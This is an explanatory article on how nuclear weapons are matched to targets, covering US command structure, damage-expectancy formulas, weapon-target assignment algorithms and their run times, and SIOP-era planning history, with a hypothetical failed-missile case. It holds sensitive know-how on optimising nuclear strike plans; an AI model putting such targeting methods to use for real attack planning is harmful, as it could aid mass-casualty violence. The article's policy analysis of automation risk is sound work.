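# Automated assignment and reassignment of nuclear weapons to targets

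## What assigning a nuclear weapon to a target involves

Nuclear war planners decide which missile or bomber will strike which target, a task they call weapon-target assignment. They usually try to do the most expected damage within limits that political leaders have set. A set of assignments, with its timings and limits, forms an attack plan, which a leader can order in whole or in part. American planners have used computers for this work since the 1960s. Faster software now makes it conceivable that an algorithm would choose the assignments and change them during an attack.

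In a hypothetical strike, a president orders the launch of twenty land-based missiles. Missile 7, whose target is a buried command post named Kestrel, develops a fault and stays in its silo. Missile 15 is due to launch four minutes later and could reach Kestrel, but it is already assigned to a coastal radar station. A person or program must then leave Kestrel unstruck, send Missile 15 there and leave the radar station unstruck, or find a reserve missile for Kestrel.

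Austin Long, a nuclear strategy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the same situation in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long writes that software could rapidly establish whether another missile is available, whether using it would leave another target uncovered, and how useful the switch would be. Availability and coverage are facts that a computer can look up. To judge usefulness, it has to rank Kestrel against the radar, which it can do only if a person has already given it a value for each, or a rule for working the values out.

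Long expects such software to make attacks more efficient, but ranks letting it redesign an attack in real time among the riskier uses of AI in nuclear command, even if it needed the same presidential authorisation as a human operator. The essay describes no particular failure to support that ranking and refers only to the rogue computers in *WarGames* and *The Terminator*. The ranking is an informed opinion, and testing it requires some knowledge of how assignment works.

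### Where assignment sits in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors, networks and command posts through which leaders direct nuclear forces. Official US documents also use a narrower term, NC2, for the President's exercise of authority as distinct from the means of exercising it, though many writers say NC3 for both. The work has five functions. The retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives the official definition of each. Applied to Kestrel, they divide up like this:

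| Function | What it covers | Its part in the Kestrel case |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Records of which missiles are in working order |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | The pairing of Missile 7 with Kestrel |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | The discovery of Kestrel and the upkeep of its file |
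| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using the weapons | The advice to the President, and the President's choice |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or end an attack, or to destroy or disable weapons | The order to the missile crews |

"Assigning" in the first row means placing a unit or weapon under a command, not matching it to a target. Matching weapons to targets falls under planning, which uses situation monitoring for information about the targets and force management for the list of usable weapons. For a plan made in advance, the staff finish this matching long before anyone consults the President.

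Planning normally comes before the President's decision and force direction, but if a missile fails, some planning has to happen during force direction. Long's essay for the Federation of American Scientists places planning towards the safer end of its scale and near-real-time optimisation within force direction at the other end. The arithmetic may be identical in both cases, but staff who plan in advance have time to examine the computer's answer before a leader orders anything, while after the order they may have none.

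The functions were already becoming less distinct. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States is modernising NC3, takes its list of functions from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. That list replaces the "planning" of older documents with "adaptive nuclear planning", which means building or changing attack plans during a crisis instead of choosing only from plans made in advance.

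### From a database entry to a launch

Public documents describe the American process far better than the Russian or Chinese one, though most details of even the American process are secret. Kestrel's path therefore follows the American process.

Assigning a nuclear weapon to a target starts with the President, who sets objectives and gives broad guidance on the use of nuclear weapons. Under *JP 3-72* (2020), the US armed forces' joint doctrine for nuclear operations, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this guidance into more detailed instructions for Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the long-range nuclear forces. If the guidance is to threaten an opponent's military command, a buried command post qualifies as a target.

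Kestrel begins as a record in an intelligence database, containing coordinates, photographs and notes on who works there. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how new data from satellites, drones and ground sensors are merged with older records to keep such a database current. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles US satellite imagery, already uses machine learning for much of the first review of images, because there are too many for people to look at. Analysts then decide what the site does, and study its size, construction and location to judge how well it would withstand a nuclear explosion.

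Kestrel moves from the database to a target list. People at Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select the targets, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*.

Planners next choose an aim point, the spot at or above which the weapon is to explode, and work out what yield and height of burst would do the required damage. The military calls this weaponeering. A burst close to the ground sends more shock down to a buried bunker, but it also draws up soil that comes back down as radioactive fallout. Computers do much of the estimating. Strategic Command holds the targeting models, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimates the effects.

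Under *JP 3-72*, commanders must also involve their legal officers in planning and targeting, and an attack may go ahead only if it is against a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. Whether the harm is excessive depends on the yield, burst height and location. If Missile 15 carries a larger warhead than Missile 7, sending it to Kestrel instead changes the fallout, so a lawyer's approval of the original pairing may not apply to the new one.

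Planners then choose a weapon for Kestrel. They look for one that can reach the aim point at the right time and with a high enough damage expectancy, the probability that the planned strike does the required level of damage. In most military planning, a headquarters leaves the detail to the services below it. For nuclear weapons, as the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020) explains, Strategic Command plans everything itself, down to the individual sortie. It must also keep the weapons from interfering with one another, since one detonation can weaken the effect of the next, a problem that planners call fratricide. If planners move Missile 15 to Kestrel, for example, it may arrive while another warhead is exploding nearby. Software has long calculated trajectories and helped to plan launches, but how much of the matching of weapons to targets it does today, and how much a human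 planner changes afterwards, is not public.

Planners then combine the Kestrel assignment with others into an attack plan, which they add to the options that a president could order. Preparing options in advance gives the staff time for analysis that a crisis would not allow. They have to plan adaptively for targets that turn up later. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, the Pentagon's public guide to the subject, lists a stage called "decision conferencing" between force planning and execution, in which the President hears from the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command and others. Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

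According to Hays, the President then proves his identity with codes from a card and selects an option. A military aide who stays near him carries a briefcase with the war plans and secure communications. If an intercontinental attack is on its way, the warning may be as short as 15 to 30 minutes. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a president would go through an option target by target, and there would hardly be time to do so in a quarter of an hour. A president may therefore order the strike on Kestrel without having heard of Kestrel or Missile 7.

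The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, puts the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. Saltini and colleagues note that software can compose the authenticated message very quickly once a person has decided. At the silos, crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to launch. Doctrine calls for centralised control and execution, so a crew whose missile fails may not choose a substitute. Someone higher in the chain of command, or a program acting on their behalf, makes that choice.

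### Four things that automation can mean

Assigning a nuclear weapon to a target is separate from deciding to launch it, recognising the target, and steering the weapon after launch. People often conflate these four tasks when they argue about AI and nuclear weapons.

Automating the decision to launch means that a machine determines whether an attack happens at all. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system, Perimeter, that would have enabled a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership once somebody had switched it on and certain conditions held. Long attributes its appeal to Soviet politics, in which the state had no clear line of succession and civilian and military leaders did not trust each other enough to delegate the decision.

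In automated assignment, a person still decides whether to attack, and a machine works out which weapon goes to which target. The machine may only advise. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend changes of target and even prepare the technical firing solution, with experienced officers reviewing each change before anyone carries it out. They note that they inferred parts of this account because so much of NC3 is classified. Under human-authorised autonomy, which goes further, a person orders the attack and an algorithm may then change the weapon assignments within set limits. In the Kestrel case, the advisory program would suggest Missile 15 on an officer's screen, whereas the autonomous program would send the missile.

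Target recognition comes before assignment. Software sorts through images or signals and labels what it finds, for example as a bunker or a truck-mounted missile launcher. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this for its intelligence and surveillance data, and Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list the monitoring of mobile launchers among the uses of computer vision. (Early-warning systems also use recognition, but to detect an incoming attack, and they have long relied on fixed rules with a human operator to confirm the result.) Long judges that machine learning on target imagery has produced no risky results so far, and that it may even prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. That may be right, but the essay cites no error rates. Recognition errors also carry over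 into assignment, so if Kestrel is really a grain store, the assignment program will still select the best missile for it.

Autonomy on board a weapon begins only after the weapon is launched. An ordinary ballistic missile's guidance computer steers towards an aim point that people chose beforehand. Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, which *JP 3-72* describes as autonomous, is meant to cross an ocean without a crew. A country could build such a weapon and still have people assign all its nuclear weapons to targets.

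Keeping the four apart also shows how two seemingly conflicting statements can both be true. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Half a year later, Long wrote that US targeting, including nuclear targeting, already had an element of AI in it. Image analysis belongs to the intelligence work that feeds NC3 from outside, so AI can be used there without being put directly into NC3. Shanahan himself worries that leaders may not notice how much of the information they receive has passed through such software. Neither writer reports a case of an algorithm reassigning nuclear weapons during an attack.

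### What can still be changed after launch

Retargeting means assigning a new target to a weapon that has not yet been launched. How much retargeting can achieve depends on what carries the weapon.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos stay on alert all the time and offer the fastest response. Nobody can recall, disable or redirect them after launch, and the same is true of ballistic missiles launched from submarines. An enemy can hardly find a submerged submarine, but communication with it is poor. It receives orders by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to some depth, and the fixed transmitters that broadcast to it cannot receive replies. A headquarters could therefore tell a submarine to take over Kestrel more easily than it could learn whether the submarine's missile had worked.

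Bombers are slower than missiles, but a commander can call them back or give them a different target until they release their gravity bombs or cruise missiles. If Missile 7 fails, its target can pass to a bomber or to a missile that is still in its silo or submarine, but not to a missile already in flight.

Some ballistic missiles, including a version of China's silo-based DF-5, carry several warheads that separate and fall towards different aim points. These missiles are harder to assign because all the aim points must lie within the area that a single missile can cover. A launch failure is also more serious, because a missile with four warheads that stays in its silo leaves up to four targets uncovered, and there may be no single replacement that can reach them all.

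The number of weapons available for such substitutions varies widely between countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia about 4,300 and China about 600, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States had deployed roughly 1,770 of these warheads and Russia roughly 1,720, on missiles or at bomber bases. China's total was growing faster than any other country's. The New START treaty, which never included China, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each under its own counting rules. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty limit.

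## Assignment as an optimisation problem

To find a missile for Kestrel, a planner or a program must know how likely each available missile is to do the required damage, and then compare the possible plans. Even a small strike, with twenty missiles matched one to one with twenty targets, has about 2.4 quintillion possible plans, which is too many for a computer to try them all.

### The damage expectancy formula

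American planners rate each pairing of weapon and target by its damage expectancy. The formula appears in SI 526-01, an instruction of June 2020 in which Strategic Command tells the armed services how to test nuclear weapons and report the results. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a partly blacked-out copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, reproduces the formula:

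Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Probability of arrival = pre-launch survival × weapon system reliability × probability of penetrating defences × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

With invented numbers for Missile 7 and Kestrel, the calculation runs as follows.

| Factor | What has to happen | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch survival | The missile survives any enemy attack until its launch | 0.95 |
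| Weapon system reliability | The warhead detonates at its planned point, leaving enemy action out of account | 0.90 |
| Penetration | The warhead gets past the enemy's defences | 0.95 |
| 1 − clipping terrain | No hill or ridge stops the warhead on its way | 0.99 |
| **Arrival** | All of the above | **0.80** |
| Damage | The explosion, if it occurs, does the required damage | 0.75 |
| **Damage expectancy** | Arrival and damage | **0.60** |

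Although every factor in the table is at least 0.75, the missile has only about a 60% chance of doing its job. The formula leaves out the chance that a valid order does not reach the crew.

SI 526-01 does not define the terrain factor. Hayes infers that it is the chance that the weapon hits the ground before reaching its burst point, which would matter most for cruise missiles that fly low and follow the terrain.

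The probability of pre-launch survival is a forecast that goes out of date. If Missile 15 is intact and about to launch, its survival factor is now 1 instead of 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, its damage expectancy rises from 0.60 to 0.63. A program that changes assignments during an attack would need to update this factor for every weapon, using reports that may be late or wrong.

The services estimate a weapon system's reliability by testing. An initial series of tests sets a reference value, and after that the services must test enough weapons each year to detect a decline in reliability. Strategic Command redacted the number of tests this requires. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If nine out of ten test missiles worked, the true reliability could lie between about 0.55 and 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling several years of flights and adding ground and laboratory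 tests would narrow the range, but a figure like 0.90 in a war plan is still an estimate with a margin of error, and the multiplication carries that error through to the result.

The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, height of burst and accuracy, the target's size and hardness, and the distance between the target and the aim point. Planners express accuracy as the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads should land. They express hardness as a three-part code: a number for the target's strength, a letter for the kind of pressure that damages it, and a digit from 0 to 9 for how much the duration of that pressure matters. Duration is included because the pressure from a larger explosion lasts longer.

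A simplified version shows how strongly the probability of damage depends on accuracy. Suppose a warhead destroys the target if it lands within a distance R and otherwise does no damage, and that its landing points scatter around the aim point in a symmetrical bell-shaped pattern. The probability of damage is then 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). An R of 283 metres and a CEP of 200 metres give the 0.75 in the table. Reducing the CEP to 100 metres raises the probability to more than 0.99.

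### The static assignment problem

Damage expectancy rates one weapon against one target. To build a plan, someone has to decide which of the many possible pairings to use together, since each weapon can go to only one target. In the static version of this problem, the planner knows all the weapons and targets beforehand and assigns everything at once, instead of firing in rounds and checking the results in between. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it like this:

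Minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, where each xᵢⱼ is a whole number, zero or more

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it. A nuclear planner would use the damage expectancy for pᵢⱼ. The planner has Wᵢ weapons of type i and assigns xᵢⱼ of them to target j. The product (Π) is the target's chance of surviving every weapon aimed at it. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and summing (Σ) over all targets gives the value the enemy can expect to have left after the attack, which the planner tries to minimise.

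The multiplication makes the problem non-linear, so the gain from a weapon depends on what else is going to the same target. Suppose Kestrel is worth 10 and each missile sent there has a damage expectancy of 0.6. One missile destroys an expected value of 6. The second helps only if the first fails, which has a probability of 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × 6, or 2.4. A third adds 0.96. At some point a missile is more useful against a lesser target that no other weapon is attacking.

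Multiplying the survival chances is correct only if the missiles fail independently, which they may not. If there is a one in ten chance that a bad batch of fuses disables every missile of the type, two missiles that each have an overall damage expectancy of 0.6 together reach 0.80, not the 0.84 that the formula gives. The error grows with each further missile because the combined damage expectancy cannot exceed 0.90.

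Even with two weapons and two targets, the obvious method can give a poor plan. Suppose an airfield and a harbour are worth 10 each. Weapon 1 would destroy the airfield with probability 0.9 and the harbour with probability 0.8. Weapon 2 would destroy the airfield with probability 0.8 and the harbour with probability 0.1. There are four ways to use both weapons.

| Assignment | Expected value destroyed |
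|---|---|
| Both weapons on the harbour | 8.2 |
| Both weapons on the airfield | 9.8 |
| Weapon 1 on the airfield, Weapon 2 on the harbour | 10 |
| Weapon 1 on the harbour, Weapon 2 on the airfield | 16 |

A program that always takes the largest available gain starts by sending Weapon 1 to the airfield, for a gain of 9. Weapon 2 could then add 0.8 at the airfield or 1 at the harbour, so it goes to the harbour, for a total of 10. The better plan sends Weapon 1 to the harbour and Weapon 2 to the airfield. This gains one point less at the first step, but Weapon 2 does well against the airfield and is nearly useless at the harbour.

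Computer scientists call the largest-gain-first method a greedy algorithm. Metler, Preston and Hofmann (1990), in *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager*, describe the same weakness in missile defence. In their example, three interceptors face three incoming objects, each worth 1. The greedy method assigns the only two interceptors that can reach the second object to the other two objects, which leaves the second without an interceptor. The expected result is 1.595, against a possible 1.95. They used a greedy method because it was fast, and added a routine that then tries swapping assignments. They also cite a study of related problems in which greedy methods always achieved at least half of the best result, although that study did not cover weapon assignment.

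If all the weapons are identical, the greedy method always finds the best plan, because an early choice cannot use up a weapon that would have suited a later target better. This guarantee does not extend to real arsenals, which mix yields, accuracies and ranges.

### Algorithms from 1958 to 2007

The problem entered the research literature in the 1950s. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) compared it with assigning people to jobs, a linear problem that mathematicians could already solve, and showed that a linear calculation would usually come close to the right answer. Ahuja and colleagues trace the underlying idea to George Dantzig, the founder of linear programming. The method uses logarithms because survival probabilities multiply but their logarithms add, so each weapon contributes a fixed amount to the total for its target. The only nonlinear part left is the curve that converts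 each target's total back into a probability, and a few straight segments can approximate it.

A year later, *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) gave a convenient algorithm for a special case of the problem. *A Review of the Literature on the Missile-Allocation Problem* (Matlin, 1970) sorted the work on the subject by type of model. Some of the research dealt openly with nuclear war. *Strategic Weapons Exchange Models* (1975) describes one program that allocates a country's strategic arsenal against the other side's population and retaliatory forces, and another that finds the cheapest arsenal for a given objective.

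In 1986 Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved that weapon assignment is NP-complete, which discouraged hopes of finding a method that was both exact and always fast. Researchers had already begun to settle for heuristics, methods that usually give good answers without a guarantee. They tried neural networks as early as 1989 and, soon afterwards, genetic algorithms, which combine parts of old plans into new ones. But without exact answers for comparison, nobody could tell how good the heuristic answers were. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues knew of no general exact method that could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets.

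Their exact algorithms use branch and bound. The computer fixes one pairing at a time, calculates the best result that any plan containing those pairings could achieve, and discards all those plans if that result is worse than a plan it already has. Their heuristic starts with a good plan and looks for chains of exchanges, in which one weapon takes the target of a second, the second takes the target of a third, and so on, for up to eight targets. In the airfield example, a single exchange turns the plan worth 10 into the plan worth 16.

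The 2007 journal article *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports tests on randomly generated problems, because real data are classified. Target values ranged from 25 to 100 and kill probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. With 80 weapons and 80 targets, the exact algorithm took about 16 hours on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, while the heuristic came within 0.0003 per cent of the same answer in 0.16 seconds. With 200 weapons and 200 targets, the heuristic took about a second and was off by less than 0.001 per cent. An actual target list might be easier or harder to solve.

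Difficulty depends on the ratio of weapons to targets as well as on size. One of the exact algorithms solved a problem with 80 weapons and 160 targets in 0.06 seconds, though it was twice as large as the one that took 16 hours. When targets outnumber weapons, a good plan seldom assigns two weapons to the same target, and the problem becomes almost linear. The hard cases are those where weapons outnumber targets, because the algorithm has to work out how best to assign more than one weapon to a target.

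### Exact answers in seconds

The 16-hour solution time has since fallen to a fraction of a second. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions within seconds to problems that used to take hours, and handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* and ran it on a desktop computer with a processor several years old.

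The method avoids the multiplication by having the computer choose one ready-made package of weapons for each target, rather than decide on each pairing separately. The computer works out the surviving value under each package once. In the airfield example, the package "Weapon 2 alone" leaves the airfield with an expected value of 2, and "Weapon 1 alone" leaves the harbour with 2. The computer then only has to add up these values and make sure that no two chosen packages contain the same weapon.

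The problem is difficult because there are so many possible packages, more than a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) per target for 80 weapons. The computer therefore starts with a few packages and finds the best plan it can make from them, temporarily allowing fractions of packages. For each weapon, it calculates how much the plan would lose without that weapon. It then searches for a new package that would reduce the surviving value by more than the combined losses for the weapons in it, adds that package to the list and solves again. When no such package exists, it removes any remaining fractions by adding constraints and, if necessary, by branching.

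| Weapons and targets | Exact method, Ahuja and colleagues | Heuristic, Ahuja and colleagues | Package method, Pytlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 12 hours | 0.11 s | 0.02 s |
| 80 and 80 | 16 hours | 0.16 s | 0.02 s |
| 80 and 160 | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 0.02 s |

Faster computers explain only part of the drop from 16 hours to two hundredths of a second. Pytlak and colleagues needed 184 seconds for 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets. They sometimes round off the last few fractions to save time. This gives up the guarantee of an exact answer, but they find the result is typically very close.

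### What NP-completeness means for a war plan

A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other hard problems. Nobody knows a fast method for any of them. For weapon assignment, the exact question is whether a plan exists that leaves no more than a given value surviving. Lloyd and Witsenhausen's proof concerns how the work grows in the worst case as the problem gets larger, and it cannot be used to predict how long a particular problem will take.

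The basic problem is easy to solve at the size of present arsenals. The United States and Russia each have somewhat more than 1,700 deployed warheads, far fewer than the 10,000 weapons that a desktop computer assigned in about three minutes. The problem's NP-completeness is therefore not a reason to think that computers cannot plan a nuclear attack.

The proof does matter for deadlines, because nobody can guarantee in advance that every problem of a given size will be solved before Missile 15 is due to launch in four minutes. In tests by Pytlak and colleagues, a problem with 5,000 weapons and 5,000 targets took 22 seconds, but raising the number of weapons to 7,500 increased the time to more than 19 minutes. Branch-and-bound methods help because they keep track of the best plan found so far and a limit on how much better any other plan could be. An officer could therefore stop the program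 after one minute and know that its plan was, for instance, within 1 per cent of the best.

A difference of 1 per cent would hardly matter next to the errors in the input. If the missiles' true reliability is 0.85 rather than the assumed 0.90, every damage expectancy in the plan is about 6 per cent too high. Beyond a certain point, spending more money on testing would improve the plan more than a better algorithm would.

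The published run times are also for a simpler problem than a real war plan. In the basic problem, the only link between two assignments is that they cannot use the same weapon. A real plan must also allow for missiles with several warheads, fratricide, and fallout from several strikes drifting over the same town. Ahuja and colleagues state that their algorithms can easily handle minimum and maximum numbers of weapons per target, but other constraints may be harder to add. According to Pytlak and colleagues, the fastest method is much harder to extend than a slower one based on straight segments, which descends from Manne's approach. The slower method still solves a problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets in 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the fastest, so extra constraints need not make the problem impractical to solve. Run times with the full set of nuclear constraints are not public.

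### Learning methods and the recent literature

Most current research on weapon assignment is about defence with conventional weapons. Pytlak and colleagues deal with air defence, where the targets are incoming aircraft, drones and missiles. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors to incoming threats. It criticises the usual practice of assigning interceptors before calculating their flight paths, because the best assignment may depend on the paths. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group funded, presents an algorithm for dividing targets among several agents that can communicate only a little.

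None of these studies covers nuclear strike planning. The static formula is the same for an interceptor and a nuclear missile, so its run times also apply to nuclear planning, but much else does not. A defender usually has no time to prepare, sees new targets appear, and may get a second shot at a target if the first misses. A nuclear strike planner has months to prepare the main plan, and Strategic Command does not want its missile crews to negotiate targets among themselves.

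Machine learning can add little to existing methods for the static problem. Exact methods already solve it in seconds, and they show how far a plan is from the best one, which a neural network alone does not. There is a stronger case for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many simulated runs, when decisions follow one another under uncertainty. But the results that Pytlak and colleagues cite took several hours for at most 60 weapons and 60 targets. Their own method, which solves the problem again after each round of firing, took less than three seconds a round for 400 weapons and 400 targets. The comparison is not quite fair, because the learning programs also had to decide how many weapons to save for later attacks. Hours of training might also be acceptable if the trained program then produced assignments immediately.

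Quantum computers could save little time on a basic problem that a desktop computer solves in three minutes. They might help more with versions that have many constraints, if they become good enough.

Ordinary optimisation software can therefore assign nuclear weapons to targets without further advances in AI. AI is more likely to affect the inputs to the calculation, for instance by identifying targets in satellite images.

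### What people have to put into the formula

The algorithms in this literature take the value of each target as an input. Ahuja and colleagues drew these values at random, but in a real plan people have to set them according to the purpose of the attack. A president who wants to end a war quickly may want the enemy's command posts left intact so that someone there can order a ceasefire. If the purpose were to prevent further launches, the same command posts might be given the highest values.

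The best plan depends on how much each target is worth, not just on their order of importance. In the airfield example, suppose that the harbour's value stays at 10 and the airfield is worth more. If the airfield is worth less than about 44, the best plan is still to attack both targets, with Weapon 1 on the harbour and Weapon 2 on the airfield. Above that value, the best plan is to send both weapons to the airfield and leave the harbour alone. The choice of plan can therefore depend on whether the airfield is worth four harbours or five, which few people could judge with any confidence.

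Somebody also has to choose what to maximise. With the airfield valued at 50, sending both weapons there gives the highest expected value but no chance of destroying both targets. Sending one weapon to each target gives a 64 per cent chance of destroying both. A commander who needs both out of action would prefer the second plan, and would have to set the program to maximise that chance instead of the expected value.

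Planners also choose how much damage to require. They must first define what counts as damage, because its probability can't be calculated without a definition. Cutting Kestrel's antennas, for example, is much easier than collapsing the bunker. Planners may then set a minimum damage expectancy for important targets. If each missile has a damage expectancy of 0.6 against Kestrel, two missiles meet a minimum of 0.8, but a minimum of 0.9 takes three. If meeting every minimum would take more weapons than are available, someone has to decide which targets may fall short.

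The formula has no penalty for using a weapon. Since even a small chance of further damage lowers the surviving value, a program that follows the formula will fire every weapon. Pytlak and colleagues remark that nobody does this in practice, and suggest including the cost of each weapon. For air-defence missiles, that cost could be measured in money. A nuclear power holds weapons back for other reasons, such as deterring a third country or being able to make further threats, and its leaders have to decide how many to keep.

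The formula does not include civilian deaths either. The 1975 allocation program counted the other side's population among its targets, so killing people counted as success. American doctrine now treats expected harm to civilians as a reason to limit or forbid an attack. The optimisation works equally well under either policy, since only the numbers and constraints that people give it differ.

A planner can account for civilian harm in two main ways. One is to forbid certain pairings of weapon and target. If Weapon 1 has a large warhead and the harbour is next to a city, a commander may rule that combination out. In the airfield example, this reduces the expected value destroyed by the best available plan from 16 to 10, which shows the commander the military effect of the restriction. The other way is to subtract something from a plan's score for each expected death. At a rate of one point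 per thousand deaths, the program would still send Weapon 1 to the harbour if that killed 5,000 more people than the alternative, but not if it killed 7,000 more. Setting a rate makes the trade-off explicit and means that somebody has to justify the number.

Fallout is harder to account for than blast because it accumulates. Three ground bursts may each be acceptable alone but together expose a town downwind to a lethal dose. A limit on fallout therefore has to apply to the whole plan, and the total depends on the wind that day. If a program moves one warhead to a new target, it has to recalculate the total, even though the other assignments have not changed.

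A numerical limit on civilian harm is also only a rough stand-in for the legal test, because a lawyer weighs that harm against the military gain, which can change. The gain from destroying Kestrel may be large at the start of a war and negligible once its staff have left. A limit that a lawyer approved at the start could then permit far too much civilian harm.

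## Plans made in advance and plans changed in a crisis

Nuclear planners can match weapons to targets long before a war or after a crisis has begun. In a fixed plan, planners do all the matching beforehand, and a leader can only order the whole attack or none of it. A plan with selectable options is also completed beforehand, but planners divide it into parts that a leader can order separately. In adaptive planning, planners build a new plan or change an existing one during the crisis.

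Suppose analysts discover Kestrel, the buried command post, on the morning of a crisis. Neither a fixed plan nor ready-made options include a weapon for it, so the staff must plan adaptively to strike it. If Kestrel had instead been in the plan already, a president with selectable options might be able to leave it out, but a president with a fixed plan would have to strike every target in it. Whichever plan the president uses, the assignments are final when the order goes out, whereas under human-authorised autonomy an algorithm could still change them afterwards.

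### The first Single Integrated Operational Plan

The closest American example of a fixed plan is SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which took effect in April 1961. Before then, several commands had written their own nuclear plans with little coordination. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes how the Air Force got the other services to accept a single plan. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force colonel, proposed a joint planning staff in Omaha. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, would lead it.

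The Army and Navy disputed the draft plan. They doubted, for example, that as many bombers would get through Soviet defences as the Air Force expected. Kent advised Power to present the plan only as an allocation of weapons to aim points that made the best use of the available forces, and to treat the likely damage separately. Power invited the other services to propose changes to the allocation, accepted all of them, and told the Secretary of Defense in December 1960 that nobody still disputed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the plan the next day, although the services still disagreed about what the attack would do.

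Kent's argument won the vote, but it is unsound as optimisation. In the airfield and harbour example, the best allocation of two weapons depends on what each target is worth and how likely each weapon is to destroy it. That calculation should include the chance of a bomber getting through, which the services were arguing about.

Planners had to ensure at least a 75 per cent chance of delivering a weapon to each release point, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The average was about 85 per cent. Part of the excess may arise because planners can only add whole weapons. One bomber with a 60 per cent chance of arriving falls short of the minimum, for example, and adding a second like it raises the chance that at least one arrives to 84 per cent.

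The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained that this rule sent several weapons to many targets. They also wanted planners to count damage from fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have reduced the number of weapons needed. The Pacific commander's representative objected that the planners found a use for every available weapon and put them all into the largest possible initial strike. An optimisation program with no penalty for using a weapon would do the same.

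SIOP-62 allowed leaders to exempt a country from the initial attack, redirect later waves before the order to execute, and recall bombers. But its 16 "options" differed only in how much warning of an attack the United States would have. Strategic Air Command concluded that the plan was essentially designed for the whole force to respond.

### How planners matched weapons to targets for SIOP-63

The Kennedy administration wanted more choice in the next plan, and its guidance reached Omaha in October 1961. A staff with 186 positions used it to write SIOP-63 in about eight months.

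The planners started with an inventory of some 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, and put the strategically significant ones into a database on computer tape. After rating these installations by importance, they used computers to group neighbouring ones into "target islands" and find the smallest number of aim points that would achieve the required damage. They then tentatively assigned a weapon to each aim point and examined its effects, including fallout on friendly countries.

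A separate group of planners assessed the bombers and missiles, and began assigning them in January 1962. For a bomber sortie, a planner took an aim point from the priority list, studied the enemy's defences, drew a route and estimated the chance that the bomber would reach it. If the chance was low, the planner tried to improve the flight. If that failed, they looked for another sortie for the aim point and another aim point for the original sortie. Although people carried out the steps, the procedure resembles a greedy algorithm with swaps.

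The staff put the details of each sortie on punched cards and sent them to the commands, which worked out the flight plans from take-off to landing. A computer then checked for timing conflicts. In August 1962, the plan covered 3,419 weapons on 1,712 aircraft, 247 ballistic missiles and 32 cruise missiles.

The Joint Chiefs asked for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to the most important military targets, such as bomber bases and known missile sites, though planners could accept less damage if they ran short of weapons. The 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with SIOP-62's 75 per cent, which was a minimum chance of delivery. Planners also had to reserve enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The 70 per cent figure set the size of the force for that part of the attack, but did not determine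 the individual targets.

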